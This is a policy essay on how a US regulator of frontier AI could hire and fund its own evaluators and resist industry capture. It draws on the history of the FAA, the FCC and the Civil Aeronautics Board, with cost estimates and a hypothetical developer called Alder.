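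Embedded evaluators would help most with the problem that MCAS exposed. Suppose Alder tests a model in March and then, in May, gives it new tools that make it much better at breaking into computer networks. An outside evaluator working from the March report might not find out until the next assessment. A government evaluator who can read Alder's internal test results and records of changes could find out the same day. The law would have to guarantee that access. The agency would also have to make one official responsible for putting the information together, because people at the FAA knew about the expanded MCAS and it did not help.

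People who work in a company's offices for years can also come to share its point of view. For this reason, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors normally stay at one nuclear power plant. AI evaluators should probably move between companies more often than that, perhaps every two years, although each move would mean losing some knowledge of the company's systems.

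The FAA's main stated reason for delegating, the amount of work, is weaker for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about OpenAI's June plan for private assessors, which the country would have to build from scratch. It argues that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Testing five companies' models would not take 10,000 people. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute already tests several companies' frontier models with their agreement.

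Expertise is the harder constraint, because most people who understand frontier models work for the developers. The Washington Examiner piece argues that licensing private evaluators would draw money and talent into a science of measurement that barely exists. That is plausible, but private evaluators would hire from the same small group of experts as the government. The government could also pay METR and similar organisations to develop tests without letting them decide whether a model passes.

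ARI suggests that the government do the assessments at first and gradually hand them to approved private firms if a healthy market develops. The government would always keep the power to step in. This order seems right because testing could start before any private firm qualified, provided the agency had the staff. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, by contrast, the largest developers' duty to hire an evaluator begins up to a year after the government licenses one that can take a client, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified.

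A sensible division of work would have government employees run the tests for the most dangerous abilities and judge any new kind of risk. Private evaluators could check whether a company follows its own safety procedures and repeat well-established tests. The regulator would choose these evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers and redo some of their work without warning. It could delegate more tests once they matured, as the FCC did with radio equipment. Company employees would still do much of the testing, because they build the models and find many of the problems first. The regulator should treat their results as evidence and make the final judgment itself.

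## Hiring experts and paying for them

A regulator that makes the final judgment on a test needs people who understand the test well enough to disagree with the company. When the Federal Radio Commission started work in March 1927, it had almost no such people. Congress had adjourned without funding it, so the commissioners relied on offices and clerks from the Commerce Department. Two of the five commissioners worked without pay because the Senate had not confirmed them.

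The Commission borrowed engineers from the Army, the Navy and the Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. John Dellinger, a radio physicist at the bureau, came on loan as chief engineer in 1928. That year he and his colleagues drew up a plan that kept 40 channels for powerful stations and made weaker stations share the rest. The plan took effect in November and greatly reduced the interference. Borrowing worked because the government already employed good radio engineers, and they had no jobs at broadcasters to return to. The Bureau of Standards is now NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but most experts on frontier AI work for the developers.

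Aviation regulators also started with existing government agencies. The Bureau of Standards tested engines, and the Lighthouse Service built the lighted airways. The Commerce Department hired pilots, many with military or airmail experience, as inspectors to examine other pilots and fly new designs. The government had paid to train thousands of pilots during the First World War, so the department could find inspectors as skilled as the people they examined.

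### How the experts fell behind

Aircraft later became much harder to understand. After the DC-10 crash in Chicago in 1979, the transportation secretary set up a committee under the National Academy of Sciences to examine how the FAA certified airliners. Its report, *Improving Aircraft Safety*, describes how a project moved through the agency's regional offices, from the engineers who dealt with the manufacturer to the managers who settled major technical disputes. The committee concluded in 1980 that delegation was sound. But it warned that FAA staff were falling so far behind the manufacturers' designees that their oversight was becoming superficial, and recommended hiring 20 to 30 senior experts.

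The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked on progress in 1993. It compared staff numbers over time, looked at training, read the FAA's internal studies and interviewed engineers at the agency and the manufacturers. In *Aircraft Certification*, Mead (1993) told a House subcommittee that the FAA had still not fixed many of the problems. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees working on new airliners rose from 299 to 1,287, while the number of FAA engineers and test pilots rose from 89 to 117. Each FAA engineer or test pilot had about eleven designees to oversee, up from about three.

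The shortage of expertise led directly to more delegation. An internal study found that FAA engineers did not understand the Boeing 747-400's flight management system, which handles navigation and monitors other systems, so they let Boeing's designees approve all of it. The agency delegated 95 per cent of the work on that aircraft, compared with 70 to 75 per cent on projects in the early 1980s.

Poor training and high turnover made it hard for certification engineers to catch up with new technology. Only one of the 12 engineers who certified aircraft software attended a software course in fiscal years 1990 to 1992. In one Seattle branch, the share of engineers with at least six years of certification experience fell from 58 per cent in 1987 to about 17 per cent in 1993. Engineers who wanted promotion had to leave the certification unit, so Boeing had to explain new technology to a new group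 on each project.

Airliners stayed safe in the meantime. Between 1983 and 1992, investigators identified the cause of 122 accidents that damaged an airliner beyond economic repair. Design, system or structural failures caused 16, and crew errors caused 84. Mead gave most of the credit to the manufacturers. A regulator can therefore lose its expertise for years without obvious harm if the companies are careful. One exception was a Boeing 767 that crashed in Thailand in 1991 after a thrust reverser opened in flight, killing 223 people. The American representative in the investigation thought the FAA had added little to Boeing's own review of that danger.

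A GAO review found that the number of engineers at the FCC fell from 310 in 2003 to 280 in 2008, and the number of economists from 63 to 54, while broadband and smartphones were giving the agency more to do. An earlier case suggests how much such experts can contribute. Michael Marcus, an engineer the FCC had hired from a defence research institute, was largely responsible for the 1985 rules that made Wi-Fi possible, and much of the established radio industry opposed those rules.

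### Attempts to catch up

The FAA began recruiting senior experts, called National Resource Specialists, in 1979. By 1993 it had decided it needed 23, had authority to hire 11 and had filled 8 posts. Certification engineers did not have to consult them. One specialist heard from an industry contact that Boeing's design for the 777 left out devices that stop cracks from spreading through the aircraft's skin. The engineer in charge had not asked for his help because she believed there was no problem. The FAA later cut its estimate to 18 specialists, issued guidance on when to involve them and had hired two more by July 1996, according to GAO.

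Congress tried a broader remedy in 1995, when it exempted the FAA from most federal personnel rules. From April 1996 the agency could set its own pay bands and hiring procedures. Air traffic controllers, who had a strong union, did particularly well. Their average base pay rose by almost half between 1998 and 2003, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The GAO found in 2003 that the FAA had not collected the data it needed to judge whether the reform worked.

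The new system did not solve the shortage of specialists. In 2019, the international panel that reviewed the 737 MAX told the FAA to check whether the office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced engineers. Flying's *GAO Questions the FAA Office of Aviation Safety’s Workforce Oversight* reports that the agency identifies the skills its engineers and inspectors need when it hires them, but also needs to assess those skills regularly afterwards. Freedom to set pay helps most when an agency spends the money on the skills it lacks. The FAA also needed better training and a career path for engineers who did not want to become managers.

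The FCC relies on a central engineering office to run its laboratory and advise the commissioners. In 1998 it added a Technological Advisory Council of outside experts. The council gives the agency cheap access to current knowledge, but it meets only a few times a year and many of its members work for companies with a stake in the rules. The FCC has also recruited recent engineering graduates through dedicated programmes, including one started in 2018. These recruits can learn the agency's work, but they cannot immediately replace someone with twenty years in the field. The GAO noted in 2009 that the FCC had no targets for the expertise it needed, which made it hard to tell whether its recruitment was succeeding.

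### Where the money comes from

Good engineers are less likely to join an agency if their jobs may disappear next year. Most federal agencies depend on annual appropriations, which let Congress supervise them but also interfere with their decisions. In late 1987, a clause in a spending bill barred the FCC from extending waivers that let Rupert Murdoch own a newspaper and a television station in the same city. The clause affected only Murdoch, and a court struck it down the next year.

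A regulator funded by industry fees can still need Congress to approve its spending each year. The FCC recovers its whole ordinary budget through fees on broadcasters, telephone companies and others, but Congress decides each year how much it may spend. In January 2019 a government shutdown closed most of the agency, including the system for approving new phones and routers.

Taxes on tickets, cargo and fuel pay for most of the FAA's budget through a trust fund, but this funding also depends on Congress renewing the taxes. In July 2011 Congress let the legal authority for the taxes and some of the agency's programmes lapse for two weeks. About 4,000 FAA employees had to stop work, and the government lost nearly $400 million in revenue.

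Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has steadier funding. It charges broadcasters, telecoms companies and large internet platforms, and may spend up to a limit agreed with the government. Most of its income does not depend on an annual vote in Parliament. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gets roughly two thirds of its income from company fees for certificates and related work, and most of the rest from the EU budget. When manufacturers start fewer projects, EASA earns less, although the aircraft already flying still need supervision. Charging per application also gives an agency some reason to keep applicants happy, though manufacturers cannot get a European certificate elsewhere.

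A levy on every covered developer would suit an AI regulator better than a fee for each review, because the agency would earn the same whether it approved a model or refused it. Congress should also let the regulator spend the money without a yearly vote, though this alone would not guarantee funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024, but the bureau's head has to request the money, and in February 2025 a new acting head requested none. An AI law should therefore make collection automatic and set a minimum amount.

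Thomas proposes a levy on companies that provide computing, with a minimum and maximum set in law as percentages of spending on computing. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers, including people who run foreign or open-weight models on American computers. No single developer could then threaten the regulator's income. But a weather service or drug company that rents computing might pay for the supervision of chatbots. A charge on covered developers, in proportion to their AI revenue or spending, would be fairer and easier to explain, although the regulator would depend on about five companies. Fixing the rate in the statute would remove most of their leverage.

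### The existing AI testing bodies

CAISI has very little money to hire and pay experts. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, but the older initials are still better known. CAISI got $10 million of the $1.85 billion that NIST received for fiscal 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

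There is some support for giving CAISI more resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that the centre could benefit from them, FedScoop (2026) reported. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a procedural rule limited that bill to $20 million, although the June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have authorised $100 million.

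The other two main government bodies that test frontier models are larger:

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | About $15 million a year | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year planned to 2029/30 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | Over 140, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit |
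| Pay for technical staff | Up to about $195,000 on the ordinary federal scale | £65,000 to £145,000 | About $55,000 to $120,000 in earlier advertisements, with little tax |
| Nationality | US citizens only | Open to other nationalities for some roles | EU citizens only |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement | Legal power to demand access where necessary |

The British institute's £66 million is worth about $88 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's funding at about one eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer puts it at slightly more than one sixth. The two figures agree once the loan is counted. The four-year plan published by DSIT, the institute's parent department, also lets managers offer jobs that last beyond the next budget.

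Funding appears to have improved results. According to Transformer, the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their leading models this summer listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This does not prove that CAISI's staff are worse, since they include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, and the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June.

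Pay does not explain the difference either, because the British institute's top advertised salary is worth about $193,000, almost the same as the ordinary federal maximum. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, lists six teams and says that none of them is hiring. The centre has lacked a permanent director since the summer. The White House removed one in April after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A larger budget would not help much if candidates doubted that their jobs or managers would last.

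The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers but a difficult hiring process. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that most staff in its safety unit have technical backgrounds. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety and compliance units have 71 people in total. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027 if the budget allows. The new staff will start on one-year contracts, extendable to at most six years, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). They will include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as AI specialists, because enforcement needs people who can build a case. The six-year limit brings in fresh knowledge, but it also forces people out at about the level of experience that the FAA's Seattle office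 was short of in 1993.

### What 200 experts would cost

Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a high-quality AI engineer. That figure is realistic for the leading companies and may be low. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, on top of salaries.

A public body does not have to match industry pay for everyone. The AI Security Institute has hired people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though its published pay scale ends at £145,000. It offers early access to several companies' models, work that affects government decisions and, according to its *Expression of Interest*, freedom from product pressure. But people who accept such a pay cut may be unusually committed or already rich, and fewer than 200 of them may qualify for an American government job. An earlier Transformer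 article, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, reported that the office had recruited well for its safety unit but still had no head of the unit or lead scientific adviser.

American law already allows some exceptions to the ordinary pay ceiling, which was $195,200 in 2025. NIST can pay moderately more for senior scientific posts. Banking regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission have their own, higher scales. A Senate bill would extend NIST's special authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

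Thomas argues that Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn $1 million, but it has done so at least once. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, pays its chief executive several million dollars a year under a 2004 law that ties pay to what private employers offer. That salary is easier to defend because the company earns its money from electricity sales. Congress might accept something similar for a few people at a regulator that the industry pays for, but probably not for 200.

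The table below uses IFP's assumptions to estimate the cost of a 200-person technical staff. Each engineer is paid $195,200 a year, and benefits, offices and other expenses add roughly $155,000, for a total of about $350,000. One support employee for every eight technical staff adds another 25 people, also at $350,000 each. IFP then adds 10 per cent for other overheads. On that larger sum, it adds 10 per cent for contractors and grants and 8 per cent for computing. The second column raises the engineers' pay to $1 million and changes nothing else.

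| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Pay of $195,200 | Pay of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 200 technical staff | 39.0 | 200.0 |
| Their benefits, offices and other expenses | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 25 support staff | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Other overheads, contractors and grants | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Computing | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| **Total** | **102.2** | **263.2** |

The cheaper version would cost about seven times CAISI's current budget, but both versions would cost less than the FCC. If five companies the size of Alder, the invented developer with $12 billion in AI revenue, split the cost of the expensive version equally, each would pay about $53 million, or 0.4 per cent of that revenue. The objections to paying everyone $1 million are therefore mostly political.

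A mixed pay scale would be easier to pass. If the regulator paid 20 leading experts $1 million each and the other 180 the federal maximum, the total would be about $118 million. The 20 could design the hardest tests and train the others. They would need a formal role in important reviews, unlike the FAA specialists whom engineers could ignore. The real budget would be higher because this estimate leaves out most of the lawyers and inspectors a full regulator would need.

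### Borrowed staff, clearances and computing

Borrowing people is quicker than hiring them. CAISI already takes guest researchers and works with non-profits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. Federal agencies can also bring in staff from universities and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which does not cover ordinary companies. Thomas would have AI developers lend experts to the committees that draft technical rules. These experts would know current methods better than most officials, but unlike Dellinger, they would expect to return to an employer bound by the rules they wrote. The regulator could use them to explain a technique or find flaws in a draft test, but permanent staff should choose the pass mark and judge the results.

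CAISI has also drawn on a company's capacity, agreeing in February 2025 to develop tests with Scale AI, which builds evaluations for government and business. The first test, DualChem, came out in October 2026 and has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

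The government chose chemistry as the subject and got a test it might not have had the staff to build alone. The work took twenty months, however, and Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. A regulator that used DualChem to judge Meta's models would need its own chemists to check the questions and make sure Meta never saw them.

Security clearances narrow the choice of staff further. Experts who test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons may need classified information about real threats. A high-level American clearance can take most of a year and normally requires citizenship. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that slightly more of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. CAISI requires citizenship for every job. The British institute starts with a basic check, prefers people who could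 pass a counter-terrorism check and requires further vetting only for some roles. An American regulator could do the same by keeping work on ordinary software, statistics and published models unclassified. New staff could do that work while they waited for a clearance.

If an advanced AI chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the $6.9 million for computing in the budget above would pay for about 320 chips running all year. That is enough for many tests of open-weight models but far too little to reproduce a frontier developer's training experiments. The British institute has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. American national laboratories could offer similar access.

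Closed models usually run on the developer's computers, so a regulator needs access to the models more than it needs its own chips. A developer that hosts the regulator's test may be able to read the questions and train its next model on them. The regulator would need a secure system that lets it run the model without copying the weights and prevents the developer from recording the questions.

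## How industries gained influence over their regulators

Skilled staff and a steady income make a regulator more capable, but it may still serve the industry's interests over the public's. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and future attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' five-year-old regulator. Olney thought the Commission was useful because it satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising very little. He also expected it to take the railways' side more often as it grew older.

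Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railways controlled their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss use the word capture for regulation that an industry has, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore supply three things:

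- a statement of what the public interest was, definite enough for someone to prove it wrong
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- evidence that the industry deliberately worked for the change and plausibly caused a good part of it

People disagree about what the public interest is, so Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that it could be inferred from the statutes Congress has passed. A motive is not enough to prove capture, and neither is a benefit to the industry, because almost any rule benefits somebody.

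Sometimes an industry and the public want the same thing. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies used for broadcasting. This limited competition for existing stations, and later writers treated it as a classic case of capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a closer study found no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and protected reception.

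A regulator may also follow a company's advice because nobody else has the information. Without that advice, the regulator of a complicated industry may have to either ban an activity or leave it alone, and both may be worse for the public. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* supports this point with a formal model in which companies that hope to influence an official produce information the official can use, so making officials completely immune to influence is not generally the best policy. The FAA relied on Boeing's data for the 737 MAX in this ordinary way, but Boeing's decision to hide an unfavourable result was not part of ordinary dependence.

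Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak if a regulation's benefits still exceed its ordinary costs plus the harm that capture adds, because the public is still better off than with no regulation. If a safety rule brings $10 billion in benefits and costs $3 billion, capture could do almost $7 billion of harm before abolishing the rule made sense. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare. If so, repairing an agency is usually better than closing it.

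### Two theories of why it happens

The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that regulatory commissions age in four stages. Reformers first struggle, sometimes for decades, to get a law passed. The young commission is eager but inexperienced, and a well-organised industry fights it in court. Once the public and Congress lose interest, the commission needs the industry's goodwill to get anything done and settles into routine. In old age it mainly protects the companies it oversees, until a scandal brings attention back.

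George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation from the start. The state can keep out competitors or fix prices, which companies cannot easily do for themselves, and politicians supply these favours in return for votes and money. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $10 a year and the money is split equally among five companies. Few households will write to Congress about $10, but each company gains $200 million a year and can hire many lobbyists.

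Stigler's theory explains well why consumers lose so many arguments over obscure rules, but his method of proof was weaker. He proposed to infer a law's true purpose from its effects, and Carpenter and Moss point out that this leads researchers to find capture almost everywhere.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress abolished at the end of 1984, is the usual example of capture in aviation. It decided which airlines could fly between which cities and approved their fares. A 1938 law gave 16 "trunk" airlines permanent rights to the routes they already flew. FindLaw (1998) notes that the new industry seemed to need protection because railways still dominated travel.

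The Civil Aeronautics Board kept protecting the established airlines long after the industry had matured. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and it granted none. It did admit some smaller local airlines after the Second World War, mostly on routes with few passengers that needed subsidies. In the early 1970s it stopped hearing most applications for new routes, and it let American, TWA and United agree among themselves to cut flights on some coast-to-coast routes.

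The Board had no power over flights within a single state, which gave its critics a useful comparison. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew inside California, and from 1971 Southwest flew inside Texas. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy compared their 1974 fares with those on similar routes between states:

| Route | Miles | Fare | Did the Board control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco | 338 | $18.75 | No |
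| Chicago–Minneapolis | 339 | $38.89 | Yes |
| Dallas–Houston | 239 | $23.15, or $13.89 at night and weekends | No |
| Las Vegas–Los Angeles | 236 | $28.70 | Yes |

The large airlines replied that California had good weather and unusually busy routes. California also regulated its airlines to some extent, so the comparison was not with a completely free market. But the local airlines put more seats in each aircraft and filled more of them, both of which the Board's policies discouraged. Airlines under the Board could not compete on price, so they added flights and served better meals, and in the early 1970s their aircraft flew about half empty. Much of what passengers overpaid therefore covered the cost of flying empty seats and did not become profit.

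Carpenter and Moss say the Board is probably the American case closest to passing their test, though they consider the proof of the industry's role incomplete. The airlines' trade association had lobbied for the 1938 Act, and airlines regularly opposed newcomers in hearings before the Board. But Congress had told the Board to prevent destructive competition, and an honest official could have read that as an instruction to keep newcomers out. By the 1970s that reading was much harder to defend, because Pacific Southwest was making money at half the regulated fare.

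The Board's last years fit Stigler's theory badly. After the Kennedy hearings, its chairman John Robson began to loosen the rules, and his successor Alfred Kahn, an economist, let airlines cut fares and enter new routes freely. Congress then passed the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. United supported deregulation, but most other large airlines fought it. They lost despite having every advantage Stigler described, partly because the fares in California and Texas made the cost of the rules easy for voters to understand.

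Capture is much easier to see in the Board's route licences than in the FAA's safety certificates. One reason is that established airlines gain when a regulator turns a newcomer away, so they can all ask for the same thing. Safety rules cost airlines money, but a crash at one airline frightens passengers away from the others, so most want their competitors to face at least some inspection. The other reason is that safety officials can point to physical tests, such as whether a wing breaks, while the Board had to judge whether a city "needed" another airline.

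The second reason is that lax safety regulation is harder to detect. Anyone could compare two fares in a newspaper, but a skipped inspection usually has no visible result. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when companies get weaker rules or enforcement than the law intended. They think it has become more common than the older kind of capture, which keeps out competitors. The FAA may therefore have been under more industry influence than its accident record suggests.

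### The FCC and AT&T

The FCC protected AT&T, the dominant telephone company, for decades and then turned against it. AT&T's local companies served about four fifths of American telephones. AT&T owned the telephones in its customers' homes, and the terms of service it filed with the FCC banned customers from attaching any equipment it had not supplied. The company said that outside equipment could damage the network or injure its workers, but the ban also kept out competitors to the equipment AT&T made.

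The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing a call. In 1948 its maker, a tiny company, asked the FCC to stop AT&T from threatening users. In 1955 the FCC sided with AT&T, finding that the cup harmed telephone service because it made voices less clear. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1956. The court noted that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and held that customers may use their telephones in ways that help them and do not harm the public.

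AT&T read the ruling narrowly and kept most of its ban. In 1959 Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, began selling the Carterfone, which let someone using a two-way radio, for example on a ranch or an oil rig, talk to someone on the telephone. The handset sat in a cradle, so the device had no electrical connection to the network. Carter sold about 3,500 before AT&T's threats to his customers ruined the business. He sued, and the court sent the question to the FCC. In June 1968 the Commission unanimously held that AT&T's ban was unreasonable and had been unlawful from the beginning.

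AT&T then allowed outside devices if customers rented a protective connector from the company. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1970 that careless connections could harm the network, but that technical standards and certification could prevent this. The FCC adopted such standards in 1975. After AT&T and state regulators lost their court challenges, people could plug approved equipment from any maker directly into a phone jack, and cheap modems and answering machines followed.

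By Bernstein's account, the FCC should have been moving closer to AT&T's point of view in its fourth decade. But by 1968 the appeals court had rejected AT&T's broadest argument, the Justice Department supported Carter, and computer companies wanted to send data over telephone lines. The FCC was no longer hearing only from AT&T and a seller of plastic cups, as it had in 1955. It is also unclear whether the 1955 decision was capture. AT&T wanted the result and argued for it, but it did so in an open hearing, and the agency had few engineers of its own to test claims about the network.

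### Officials who join the industry

In January 2011 FCC commissioner Meredith Attwell Baker voted to let Comcast, the country's largest cable company, take control of NBC Universal. Four months later she announced she was going to work for Comcast. Critics of this "revolving door" between agencies and companies worry that officials go easy on a future employer. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, reviewed seven commissioners who had left the FCC since the early 2000s and found that they had taken company board seats and senior advisory jobs.

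Two early studies tested whether FCC commissioners' careers in the industry affected their votes. William Gormley found in 1979 that commissioners who had worked in broadcasting voted for the industry more often than their colleagues did, although party predicted votes better. Jeffrey Cohen tracked commissioners' votes over their careers and reported in 1986 that an industry background made little difference. Commissioners who later joined the industry had supported it less than others for most of their time in office, but their support rose in their last year. Both studies rest on little data, because the FCC had only seven members at a time and most of its votes were unanimous.

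Later studies cover many more people, but the findings still conflict. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) covers the careers of 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 companies. At more than half of the companies, at least one of these people had worked for a federal agency. After a company hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year was 74 to 87 per cent higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. It was also more than twice as likely to renegotiate its contracts, and the price increases were 24 per cent larger.

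Much of the gain came after the official had moved, which suggests that companies were mainly buying knowledge and contacts. It does not rule out favours beforehand, since the chance of a contract was also higher in the year before the move. Contracts are also different from safety decisions. Emery and Faccio's review of other research is more useful on that question, but it points both ways:

- Patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.
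- About 38 per cent of state insurance commissioners between 2000 and 2018 went into the insurance industry, and those who did had been more lenient. Oversight was stricter in states that restricted such moves.
- In studies of financial and telecommunications regulators, tough officials were at least as likely as lenient ones to get industry jobs, perhaps because toughness showed their skill.

A plausible explanation is that leniency helps an official's career when the official makes many small decisions about one possible employer and few people check them, while toughness helps when the work is public and a good lawyer or examiner can build a reputation. An AI evaluator who marks a confidential test for one of five companies seems closer to the patent examiner's position. Publishing the evaluator's reasoning would make the job a little more like the prosecutor's.

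### How AI companies influence policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Frontier AI meets all three. A standalone AI regulator would also oversee only one industry, and *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that such agencies run the highest risk of capture. R Street expects leading AI companies to help write the first rules and use them to raise their competitors' costs.

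Most experts in one interview study were more worried that the rules would be too weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, held 17 interviews in early 2024 with people in government, universities and advocacy groups. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition, and one of those thought that barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most did not think that American AI policy was already captured. They described these channels of influence most often:

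| Channel | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks people discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Funding or steering academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |

The sample was small and included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the figures reflect what informed outsiders noticed. Some channels have also become more important since early 2024. Donations came up as a significant channel in only four interviews, but in August 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million in commitments. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million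 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also increased their federal lobbying, from under $300,000 each in 2023 to about $3 million each in 2025. These are modest sums for such companies, and Meta spent more than $26 million on all its issues in 2025. The companies want different things, which makes it harder for the industry as a whole to capture a regulator. They are most likely to unite against measures that would burden all of them, such as a large levy or evaluators they cannot choose.

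People also move between government and industry in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the body that is now CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Scott Kupor, a member of the president's SI Force, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he entered government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, came from Scale AI, the company that built CAISI's chemistry test. CAISI's predecessor signed the agreement with Scale before the Senate confirmed Kratsios, which makes that connection less suspicious than it looks. Career moves alone cannot show whether anyone made a different decision because of them.

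The same caution applies to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues that found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, for instance by saying that regulation stifles innovation, and companies' evasion or disputed reading of existing laws. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a company that breaks copyright law has not captured a regulator, and some people honestly believe that regulation stifles innovation. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure how much capture occurs.

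Written comments to agencies give little sign that companies overwhelm officials with research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. But citation counts don't capture the information that matters most to a regulator of frontier models, such as unpublished test results and records of internal incidents. Companies can share this information privately or withhold it, and the citations in their comments don't show which they did.

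Suppose that Alder, the invented chatbot developer, persuades the regulator to relax its test of whether chatbots help users with dangerous pathogens. If Alder's scientists showed that the old test counted harmless answers as failures, and independent biologists agreed, the regulator learned something from the company. If the evidence was thin and the official responsible joined Alder six months later, it is reasonable to suspect capture. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know what Alder told the official, what other experts said and why the official sided with Alder.

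### Which safeguards would help

Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they lobby their old agency or, in stricter versions, before they join a company it regulates. The weaker version leaves large gaps. The New Republic's *The FCC's Revolving Door Is Shameless* (2011) noted that former FCC commissioner Meredith Baker could not lobby the FCC for two years but could immediately lobby Congress for Comcast. The same article describes a move to industry that helped consumers. In 1971 the young telephone company MCI hired Kenneth Cox, who had voted in its favor as an FCC commissioner. His knowledge of government helped MCI provide evidence for the antitrust case that broke up AT&T.

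The insurance study suggests that stricter limits on taking industry jobs can work, but they may make it harder to recruit. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) describes research on the federal government by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao. They found unusually many employees earning just below the salary at which some of these limits begin to apply. Some officials apparently give up a raise to keep the option of an industry job. An AI regulator competing with million-dollar pay could lose many good candidates if it barred all departing staff from the industry for years.

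People who approve or block AI models should wait a year before working for any covered developer, and the regulator should pay them during that year. If ten people left each year, each earning the federal maximum of $195,200, this would cost about $2 million a year. Engineers who only build tests could join a developer sooner if they had no part in reviewing it. Recruits from developers should sell their shares before they start, since a single approval could change the shares' value by more than a year's government salary.

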